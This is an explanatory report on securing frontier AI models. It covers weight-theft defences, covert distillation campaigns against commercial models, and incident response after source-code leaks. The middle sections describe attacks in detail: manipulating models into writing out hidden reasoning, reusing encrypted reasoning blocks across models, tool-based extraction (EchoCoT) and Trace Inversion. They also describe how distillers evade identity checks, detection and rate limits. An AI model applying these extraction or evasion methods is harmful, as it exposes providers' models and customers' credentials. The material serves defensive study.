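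Such an attacker sees raw data without the index that shows which part of the model it belongs to. This is usually a small obstacle, since standard software stores weights in long, orderly blocks. CloakLM removes that order by loading the layers in a random sequence, scattering each one across the chip's memory, and filling spare capacity on the connection with meaningless traffic. The server keeps the index, so the model still works normally.

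The CloakLM researchers copied the contents of a chip's memory and tried to reassemble the model. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The meaningless traffic also made copying 48 gigabytes take more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

The evidence on the connection attack is weaker. The researchers had no device for intercepting the traffic, so they simulated one. They also attacked a small image classifier rather than a language model. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

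CloakLM caused no measurable delay once a model was running, provided it rearranged the memory only occasionally. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, or 35.5 seconds for a 30-billion-weight model. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take an extra 37 minutes to load, or less if several machines loaded parts of it at the same time.

These results show that CloakLM defeats attacks designed for orderly memory, but not how it would fare against someone who had studied it. Brown and colleagues' study of another defence gives a reason for caution. That defence repeatedly transforms a model's weights without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. An attacker could undo much of the transformation mathematically, and the researchers recovered one usable layer with little computing power, although recovering the whole model looked much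 harder. CloakLM scrambles memory in a different way, but its designers also expect attackers to adapt, and they aim to make theft more expensive rather than impossible.

CloakLM offers no protection if an attacker controls the server, but Rinberg and colleagues' method addresses that case. A company that rents its chips needs protection against both this threat and the one CloakLM addresses.

### Tamper-resistant hardware and isolated networks

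A tamper-resistant module would hold the weights in a sealed device designed to release only the model's answers, and to protect or erase its contents if someone opens it. This would help against dishonest data-centre staff and thieves who steal equipment. The experts ranked such a module eighth in importance, but *AI Security Priorities* describes it as something to design and build, so companies cannot yet rely on it. It would probably be expensive, slow to develop and difficult to repair. It could also fail through a design flaw or a compromised supplier, and someone could still get weights out by hiding them in the answers.

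A company can isolate a whole network sooner than it can develop new hardware. In May 2026, Anthropic said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security rules, mostly to measure how much the rules would slow down work. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include matching physical security, and Anthropic has set separate goals for that as it builds its own data centres.

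### Many customers, rented machines and on-site models

A research model used by 50 people can run at one site with very low egress limits, but a commercial model needs copies in many places, and its outgoing traffic is large enough to hide a theft. A company could keep its strongest unreleased models on a single-site network with strict limits and accept more exposure for the models it already sells. This works only until it releases the stronger models, so it has to improve the protection of its public service before then.

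When a company rents machines, the cloud provider's staff, buildings and other customers become possible threats. The company can control its own software but must rely on the provider for much of the rest. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners that host its models must apply equivalent controls, including background protections against insiders, code review by more than one person, detailed logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. A contract can require these measures, but the company needs inspections to know whether the partner follows them.

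On-site deployment, where a customer runs the model on its own machines, removes most of the developer's control. The customer owns the network, so the developer cannot enforce egress limits, and a 2-terabyte weight file fits on a portable drive. The leak of an older Mistral model by a customer's employee shows that weights can leak even when the customer company is honest. Confidential computing can make copying harder, but people at the customer's site still have unlimited time to examine the machine. A developer should therefore offer on-site deployment only for models it could accept losing, at least until tamper-resistant hardware is available.

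## Limiting what can be copied through the API

Even if a company keeps its weights in a guarded data centre, a rival can copy much of what the model can do by training its own model on the answers the company sells. This is called distillation. It requires no break-in, and most of the individual requests look like ordinary use.

### How the copying works

Developers routinely distil their own models. A large "teacher" model answers a set of questions, and a smaller "student" model trains on the results until it responds in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this authorised distillation when it happens within one company or under a licence that permits it. A rival can do the same with somebody else's model:

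1. It writes or collects prompts that call for the abilities it wants.
2. It sends the prompts through many accounts and saves the answers.
3. It trains a student on them, finds out where the student is still weak, and writes more prompts.

Distillation starts again when a better teacher model appears. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic caught the Chinese company MiniMax in the middle of a distillation campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

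In the training step, the student sees a question *x* and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's text *y* more likely. It does this by reducing the sum:

−Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's text, given the question and the preceding tokens. Each token to which the student gives a low probability changes the student a little, so it learns more from a long worked solution than from a one-line answer.

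An attacker can also have the teacher model grade answers, then train a student model to earn high grades without copying any of the teacher's wording. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers against written criteria.

Skills visible in a model's output, such as coding, using tools and reasoning step by step, transfer well to a model trained on that output. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds that the gains spread to other subjects. In the company's research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. The report gives no figures for this.

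Some things transfer badly from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs. A small student can store fewer obscure facts than its teacher. Classifiers and account monitoring stay on the provider's servers, and a student learns to refuse harmful requests only if its owner leaves refusals in the training data. Training on answers alone can even make a student worse. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test fell from 71.2% to 61% after it was trained on another model's answers.

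Hidden reasoning is better training material than the summaries and answers customers see because it contains the steps between question and answer, including wrong turns and corrections. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student model, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on a post the company published in November. OpenAI trained one copy on complete reasoning, some of it from a teacher model at the level of its Astra model, and the other on the summaries and answers. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

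### The campaigns on record

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Total reported in February | Later period | Exchanges in later period | Average per day |
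|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | No count given | – |
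| SenseTime | – | – | No count given | – |

An earlier count for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the table. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic put the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

These totals do not measure how much training data the companies collected. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it already had. Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included customers' data. One engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

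Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies reach it through proxy services, also known as transfer stations, which resell access. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate businesses. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A company can also get Claude's outputs without querying it, as SenseTime did by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

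OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in the first week of July and targeted its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to make them reproduce that reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

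Three weeks earlier, on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had made their own accusation in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies estimated that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying details.

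The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of saying that the government directed them.

Five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's reports. The advisory is only partly independent confirmation, since the agencies may have relied on what American developers told them. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be good evidence, but outsiders can't check it because the logs are private.

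### The replies, and how much distillation explains

None of the six companies responded when reporters asked about the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Other critics have questioned the accusers. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. A developer that trained on authors' books without asking is in a weak position to object when others train on its model's text. But that doesn't excuse using stolen cards and access keys, or forwarding customers' data without telling them. Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to doing it covertly and without permission.

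The harder dispute is over how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It also says DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure excludes the cost of acquiring distilled data.

The volumes suggest a smaller role, at least for DeepSeek's early models. If each of the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, whereas developers train large models on trillions. A campaign of that size cannot supply a model's basic language ability, or the chips and engineers needed to build it. But Anthropic saw only the traffic to its own models, and DeepSeek may have collected more elsewhere.

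The number of copied exchanges is also a poor guide to how much they improve a model. Zhang and colleagues greatly changed a small model's mathematics score with about 10,000 examples, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Distillation probably explains a good part of how well these models reason and use tools, but much less of their underlying abilities. Only the accused companies could settle this, by training the same model with and without the copied data.

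### The contest over hidden reasoning

In early attempts to get hidden reasoning, companies asked the model for it. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude reason in the visible part of its reply. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

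To avoid storing reasoning on their own servers, providers send it to customers' software in encrypted blocks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that these blocks had a more serious weakness, which was that customers could not read or alter a block but could use it somewhere else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each seemed to use a single key for all its customers and models.

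An attacker could therefore obtain a block from a strong model and give it to a weaker one from the same company. The server decrypted the block, the weaker model treated the contents as its own earlier thinking, and the attacker persuaded it to write them out. The strong model's training against revealing its reasoning didn't prevent this, because the request went to the weaker model. In July, any Claude model tested could read another's blocks, except those from Fable 5, and any Gemini model could read any other's.

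Panfilov and colleagues could not compare the extracted reasoning with the originals, which only the providers have, so they compared its length with the length the providers reported. Those reports should be accurate because providers bill for reasoning by the token. On 120 programming problems, the two lengths were usually close. The extracted text was also more detailed than the official summaries, although this does not prove that it matched the originals word for word.

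Encrypted blocks from other people's logs give stronger evidence that the method recovered real content. Developers often publish logs of their work with coding agents without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 of these blocks and found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information, some of which did not appear in anything the user had typed. Anyone who has shared such a log should revoke the keys the agent had access to.

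Anthropic says two rivals, Moonshot and DeepSeek, exploited the same weakness by saving references to Claude's reasoning, then opening new sessions and getting Claude to turn the references back into text.

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the providers had patched the flaw by August. Tying each block to its own account, model and conversation takes away some flexibility from developers, since a block that works with every model lets them switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed it.

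EchoCoT needs only one model and one session. When a model calls an outside tool, such as a calculator, it has to keep its reasoning until the result comes back. Qu and colleagues supplied their own tool and used its replies to press the model to copy its reasoning into the next call. Tying reasoning blocks to a conversation doesn't prevent this, because the reasoning never leaves that conversation.

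They first tested the method on three open models, whose real reasoning they could see. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text was within 10% of the original's length and at least 90% of the tokens matched exactly. The better version of the method succeeded on 31% to 66% of questions, depending on the model. When at least 99% of the tokens had to match, it succeeded on 23% to 46%.

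The results for commercial models are less firm. Qu and colleagues extracted 33,463 tokens from one Gemini model when the reported length was 32,948. The lengths differ partly because the two counts use different tokenizers. But the researchers also made several attempts at each question and kept the one closest to the reported length, which accounts for some of the agreement. Asking the model to use the tool may also change its reasoning. Its final answers matched its usual ones in 84% to 93% of cases.

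The flaw that Xint found in OpenAI's compaction feature in October reopened the earlier route from one model to another. Providers have to apply the same restrictions to every feature that stores, shortens or forwards reasoning, and repeat the tests whenever they add such a feature.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get models to reason visibly, which no handling of encrypted blocks can prevent. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, or set it as low as it would go, and gave the models a tool with a space to think in. The models reasoned there instead. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25% with no reasoning, 91.3% with visible reasoning and 97.5% with its normal hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.8% with visible reasoning and 97.5% normally.

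This visible text serves much the same purpose as the hidden reasoning, though it is not a copy. Verbatim extraction matters a great deal for privacy, because a password with one wrong character is useless, but less for distillation, where a student model only needs good examples.

Luo and colleagues gave Astra's reasoning to other models to read. The reasoning is so brief that weaker models made less use of it and sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already contained, whereas stronger models lost little. Luo and colleagues did not train the models on the text, so this only hints that terse reasoning might be harder to distil.

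### Whether hiding reasoning protects it

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a rival needs the hidden reasoning at all. Their method, Trace Inversion, reconstructs plausible reasoning from what a customer can see:

1. The attacker collects questions, reasoning and answers from an open model that shows its work.
2. It summarises this reasoning in the style of the commercial model's summaries.
3. It trains an "inversion" model to turn a question, summary and answer back into full reasoning.
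4. It applies the inversion model to the commercial model's summaries and answers, then trains a student on the results.

The commercial target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose summaries were typically about a quarter as long as its reasoning. A small Llama model trained on reconstructed reasoning scored 52.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 16.4% when trained directly on the summaries and answers.

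This comparison slightly overstates how well the method works, because the inversion model had learned from DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model that may account for some of the student's improvement. A second test used a much weaker open model. On a set of science and mathematics problems, a Qwen student trained on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini scored 31.6%, while one trained on the weak model's own reasoning scored 19.7%. GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries therefore contributed something that the weak model could not supply.

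The reconstructions are not accurate copies. When Zhang and colleagues targeted R1, so that they could check the reconstructions against the original, the version based on the weak model produced text that was about 81% as long as the original and scored 53 out of 100 for shared words. Withholding the summaries only reduced the score to 49, so a provider gains little secrecy by removing them.

Hiding reasoning still slows a rival down. In OpenAI's experiment, complete reasoning was better training material than summaries and answers, and a rival without it has to build and run another model to reconstruct it. But OpenAI used the summaries as they were, and a student trained on reconstructions might have closed part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' student models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and the method may help a company less if its own model already reasons nearly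 as well as the target.

### What each defence achieves and costs

| Defence | Evidence that it helps | How a distiller gets round it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Anthropic bans accounts that fail them | Stolen keys, resellers, bought transcripts | Delay, less privacy, exclusion of some users |
| Traffic detection | Large numbers of bans; at least one campaign caught midway | New accounts, traffic mixed with real requests | Wrongful bans |
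| Rate limits | Simple arithmetic | More accounts | Interrupted work for heavy users |
| Summarised reasoning | OpenAI's student experiment | Extraction or reconstruction | They cannot check how the model reached an answer |
| Watermarks | Plausible in principle, no reported use in these campaigns | Rewriting the text, using the teacher only to grade | Possibly slightly worse wording |
| Altered outputs | No published measurements | Comparing answers across accounts | Worse answers without warning |

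**Identity checks** make each account harder to obtain. They are most useful for customers who want high volume or access to the strongest models, since a business asking for either can reasonably expect to show who it is. Anthropic asks for verification only when it sees signs of resale or use from a country it does not serve, so most customers are not asked. Identity checks don't stop someone using a key stolen from a verified customer, or a company that buys transcripts without opening an account.

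**Traffic detection** looks for patterns across many requests. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts can indicate copying. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are other clues. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI also watches for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate synthetic data in bulk.

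OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, 新智元 reports. But replacement accounts can appear within hours, Just Security notes, so the number of bans is a weak measure of success. Detection also works less well against a company that forwards its own customers' questions, since much of that traffic is ordinary use.

Wrongful bans are hard to avoid when distillers are a small minority. Suppose 20,000 of a service's ten million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. The detector will flag 18,000 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers, so more than a third of the flagged accounts are innocent. A July post on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"* (2026), may describe such a ban. The user denied any bulk or automated use and had waited three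 days for a reply to an appeal. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the complaint, but a provider that bans at this scale needs people to review appeals quickly.

**Rate limits** are a weak defense against copying that is spread across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Under a limit of 100 requests per account per day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts for the same volume, which is not far beyond what one proxy network already ran. The same limit would not have affected Moonshot, which relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. But it could affect an honest developer, whose coding agent could use up 100 requests in a morning. Limits work better when the provider applies them to groups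 of linked accounts, but this requires good detection of those links first.

**Watermarks** would help a company prove copying but would not prevent it. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose tokens from one half. A student model trained on enough of this text may acquire the same bias. If it chose tokens from the favoured half 51% of the time instead of 50%, a sample of 10,000 tokens would prove little, because chance alone would produce a share at least that high in about one in 44 samples. With 100,000 tokens, the probability of such a result by chance would be less than one in a billion. Both figures assume that the choices are independent.

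A rival can weaken the watermark by having its own model rewrite the text. Trace Inversion has this side effect because the attacker's model writes all the reasoning, and only the answers keep the provider's wording. Grades also carry almost no watermark. Neither of Anthropic's reports lists watermarks among the company's defences against distillation.

**Altered outputs** are the most contentious option. The joint advisory suggests that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers. A distiller may then spoil its own training data by using the altered answers. Decoys like those mentioned in Claude Code's leaked source serve a similar purpose. The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to find out. The detector in the example above would affect about 10,000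 such customers.

Unlike a ban, altered outputs can go unnoticed by the user. In June, AI researchers objected to a similar hidden restriction on Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw it within a day. A provider that uses altered outputs should send them only to networks it has already tied to fraud through other evidence, such as stolen cards.

Others doubt that any combination of these measures will be enough. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that companies had had mixed success in preventing misuse and had to balance prevention against easy access to their products. Uren (2026) is more pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, sees distillation as a technical problem with technical solutions, but the company's stated aim is only to ensure that distillers get less material, more slowly and at a higher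 price.

Zhipu's behaviour suggests that this aim is realistic. It first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Developers therefore gain from warning one another about the accounts and methods they detect, and from giving older models still on sale the same protection as new ones.

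## Responding after a leak

A company can't take back a leaked file, but it can limit the harm. It can revoke exposed keys in the first hours and fix flaws over the next few days, before attackers exploit them. Months later, it is mostly adjusting to what outsiders already know.

### The first hours

The company should start by withdrawing the file. For Claude Code, this meant removing version 2.1.88 from npm and closing the storage archive that its source map pointed to. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but by then developers had made more than 40,000 forks (personal copies on GitHub that stay linked to the original project), according to *Inside Claude Code*. Withdrawal came too late to contain the leak, but it stopped the official package from supplying new copies. It may also help in court, where a company has to show that it tried to keep its secrets.

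Replacing exposed keys does more good, because a cancelled key is useless to everyone who copied it. But it is easy to miss one. In May 2026, attackers corrupted TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that someone used a GitHub token linked to that attack to copy about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec. The token worked through a former employee's account, and CrowdSec learned of the theft on 16 September, four months after the TanStack attack.

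A company should list every key that an affected computer or account could reach, including those of former staff and automated build systems, and cancel them all. It should then check whether anyone used those keys before they stopped working.

That check needs logs, which many systems overwrite after a few weeks. Staff should copy the logs to separate storage before they rebuild any machine, since rebuilding can erase the evidence. Download records can show how many people fetched a file and from which addresses. The company may need these records months later if someone offers its code for sale.

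The company also has to establish exactly which files left, in which version and over what period. Its first public statement should go no further than the evidence. Mistral AI reported in *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) that the attack had reached one developer's device but not its wider infrastructure. The company removed the corrupted packages within about three hours and closed the investigation two days after publishing its notice, but thieves put a large collection of its code up for sale that month. Customers may take "no impact on infrastructure" to mean that nothing was lost, so a company should say separately whether any code left.

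Leaked source code lists the packages it needs, including internal ones the company never published. If those names are unclaimed on a public registry such as npm, an attacker can register them and upload malware. Anyone who tries to build the leaked code may then install the malware, and so may the company's own staff if their build software checks the public registry first. The company can prevent this by registering the names itself, which takes only minutes.

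### The first days

Adversa AI published its finding about deny rules two days after the Claude Code leak, so a company may have very little time to search its own code for flaws. Its engineers have advantages over outsiders because they know which parts of the program worried them and can run the same AI tools with far more background knowledge. They should also reopen old flaw reports they dismissed because an outsider was unlikely to find the weak point.

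A patch protects only the customers who install it. After the leak, Anthropic directed users to its own installer, which avoids npm's long chain of outside packages and can apply security fixes automatically. TechSpot advised those who stayed with npm to remove version 2.1.88 and pin a version known to be safe.

Some customers needed different advice because of the unrelated attack on the npm package axios that day. Users who had installed only the leaked version of Claude Code needed to replace it, but those who had also received one of the two corrupted axios releases had to assume that attackers controlled their computers. Security researchers told this second group to replace every password and key on the machine and reinstall the operating system. A company in this position should send two separate notices, because a single vague warning would lead some people to wipe healthy computers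 and others to keep using infected ones.

Criminals also exploit the publicity. By 1 April, a day after the leak, they had set up GitHub repositories offering "leaked" copies of Claude Code, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*. Some of the repositories appeared near the top of Google's results. The downloads contained two pieces of malware: Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. In the week after the leak, Trend Micro found 104 new repositories with related keywords in their names or descriptions, and confirmed that two distributed malware.

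The criminals had been running this operation since at least February, using the names of more than 25 software products. They moved quickly because they only had to relabel malware they already had. When GitHub removed a repository, they opened another account. A company can report the fakes, but it will protect more people by immediately announcing where its genuine software is available and warning that any "unlocked" version is malicious.

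### Copies and takedowns

Published counts of the copies differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Trend Micro reported that thousands of GitHub repositories held copies within hours of the leak on 31 March. On 1 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories at Anthropic's request. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* describing these as "copies and adaptations", but most were probably neither.

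Many of the repositories that GitHub disabled were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. Within hours, Anthropic cut its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, as Jenkins (2026) explains in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. About 99% of the disabled repositories therefore fell outside the final request. The figure of 40,000 forks may also include legitimate ones, and no count covers the copies that people kept on their own computers.

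Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects websites that follow a set procedure from liability for what their users post. The copyright owner sends a notice, and the website removes the material without a judge first reviewing the claim. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice to get the material restored, as GitHub explains in its policy.

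A large number of forks makes takedown mistakes more likely. Since GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), copyright owners have had to name each fork they want removed, because a fork can differ greatly from its parent. But a note that GitHub (2025) attached to an earlier Anthropic complaint describes an exception for networks of more than 100 linked repositories. If the owner alleges that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the parent, GitHub can disable the whole network. It disabled 438 repositories in response to that complaint. The same exception probably explains how one request affected 8,100 repositories in 2026.

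One of the disabled forks belonged to a developer known as Theo and contained no leaked code, only an edit to one of the tool's instruction files. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company had not meant to take down legitimate forks. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the episode DMCA abuse and said such takedowns were illegal. US law penalises people who knowingly make false infringement claims in takedown notices, so it probably does not cover an honest mistake. Anthropic could still have avoided the mistake by checking each repository for a file that existed only in the leak.

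WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* calls takedowns "largely symbolic" once code has spread this far. That is true for attackers, since anyone looking for flaws could keep a private copy. Takedowns still make the code harder for casual users to find and discourage businesses from building on it openly. A company should request them but prioritize patching.

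### Rewrites in other languages

Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python, and called the result Claw-Code. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that it gained 100,000 stars on GitHub in a day. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than copying. Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote about it on 30 April.

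Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not the ideas behind it. Software companies have traditionally relied on this to recreate programs using two teams. One studies the original and describes what it does, and the other writes new code from that description without seeing the original. An AI system can do both jobs in one night, but it is then much harder to show that the part writing the new code had no exposure to the original.

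The Claw-Code project cites independent audits that found no Anthropic source code in it. Jenkins considers that claim legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs. Courts have allowed some copying that lets one product work with another, but Jenkins doubts that these rulings would clearly cover an adaptation that competes with the original. A company should therefore plan for a usable rewrite to appear within a day and stay available, whatever a court eventually decides.

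### What the law can still do

Anthropic has a more basic problem with copyright, because about 90% of Claude Code was reportedly written with Claude Code. US courts have held that a work needs a human author, and Jenkins notes that the US Copyright Office refuses protection where the AI system, not a person, determined the creative elements. Anthropic could reply that its engineers designed the program, directed the model and revised what it wrote. If that argument succeeds, copyright may cover the human contributions and the overall arrangement, but not individual files that the model wrote by itself. No court appears to have settled how much human direction software needs to qualify for copyright, so companies that expect to rely on it should keep records of what their engineers decided and changed.

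Trade-secret law does not require a human author. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Once a method is generally known, it stops being a secret, even if the owner published it by accident. A defendant could also argue that Anthropic's measures were not reasonable, since it had already shipped source maps by mistake in 2025.

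Some protection survives an accidental leak. The Act can apply to people who use a secret after learning that they received it through someone else's mistake, which gives a company an argument against a competitor that downloaded the code on the first day. That argument weakens as the contents become common knowledge, and it doesn't apply to a competitor that works out the same method independently or by lawfully studying the product. Anything that did not leak, such as the software on Anthropic's servers, remains secret.

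A company is in a stronger legal position if its stolen code has circulated only among a few criminals than if thousands of people have read it. It therefore has a reason to act quickly when thieves threaten to publish.

Criminal law can reach the people responsible for a theft, including insiders such as Linwei Ding, who was convicted over Google's files. Australian police arrested two men aged 21 and 23 on 26 August over the attacks that hit Mistral, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). Prosecutors allege that they were core members of TeamPCP, the group that had offered Mistral's code for sale. The police say the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole the credentials of over half a million users. Arrests may prevent further attacks, but they do not retrieve the files, and Mistral code was on sale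 again 22 days after these.

### The following months

After fixing the urgent flaws, the company should replace the exposed details that attackers could still use. Changing a numeric threshold achieves little if the next release ships the new number to customers, so the company should move the check to its servers where possible. It can also rewrite its system prompts to disrupt attacks that depend on the old wording. Anthropic can also vary the decoy tools that its servers send to suspected copiers.

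Plans are harder to replace. The company should assume that competitors have read about every unreleased feature and decide for each one whether to release it sooner, change it or carry on as before. Keeping an announcement secret has little value if competitors already have the code.

### Old code on sale again

The Mistral code that resembled May's leak appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September 2026, in an advertisement headed "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Within about a day, Mistral publicly denied any intrusion into its systems, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*.

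Thieves and their customers can resell the same file many times. In May, TeamPCP asked for about $25,000 for 450 repositories, about 5 gigabytes of code for training, testing and delivering models. It threatened to release everything free if no buyer appeared, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Because recent code is worth more, anyone who obtained a copy could later advertise it as new.

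A company can date a sample of stolen code offered for sale by comparing it with the change history of its own repositories. Suppose the known theft happened on 12 May. If the sample contains a function that an engineer first wrote on 3 June, the seller must have another source, and the company has a new breach to investigate. If the sample contains nothing written after 12 May, an old leak is the likely explanation, although a new intruder might have copied an old backup or might be showing buyers only the older files.

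The company has to check its recent logs for unusual copying. It should also look for access keys in the leaked sample and check when they were issued. If the company added hidden markers before the theft, they can identify the exact copy that leaked. A public denial is safer after these checks. Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media* summarises a later report that Mistral had investigated and found no evidence of a compromise.

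CrowdSec's case was the reverse of Mistral's, because the company learned in September of a theft that had happened four months earlier. CrowdSec (2026) confirmed that the code was genuine, searched it for keys that would give an intruder further access, and reported finding none so far. It considered the immediate danger low because most of the code had changed considerably since May. It also argued that its service depends on a large network of users, which nobody can copy from a repository. Both arguments are reasonable, but the intruder had four months to use whatever the code contained, so an old leak that has just been discovered needs the same urgent search for keys and flaws as a new one.

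### When weights or methods leak

| What leaked | What the company can change | What outsiders keep |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | It can cancel the key within minutes | Anything they copied with it first |
| Source code | It can fix flaws and redesign checks over days or months | The old design, the comments and the plans |
| Weights | Nothing in the stolen copy | A working model, with safeguards they can remove |
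| Training method | Nothing, except by developing a better one | The method, for as long as it is useful |

Unlike leaked code, which goes out of date, stolen weights keep working as they did on the day of the theft. The company can strengthen its network security, warn the government and other developers, and ask websites to remove public copies. Copyright may be a poor basis for those requests, since an automated process produced the weights. The company also has to reassess the model's dangers, assuming that someone is running it without monitoring.

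A company whose method is stolen might never learn who is using it. If the company can identify the recipient early, a court may order them not to use or share the method. Such an order is hard to enforce against people who have already learned the method, and even harder to enforce in another country.

The best chance to stop a theft of weights is while the file is still transferring. If staff cut the connection halfway through a 44-hour transfer, the thief has only half the file, which will not run as the complete model. Security staff therefore need permission to disconnect a weights server immediately, even if that interrupts service for customers and the alarm turns out to be false.
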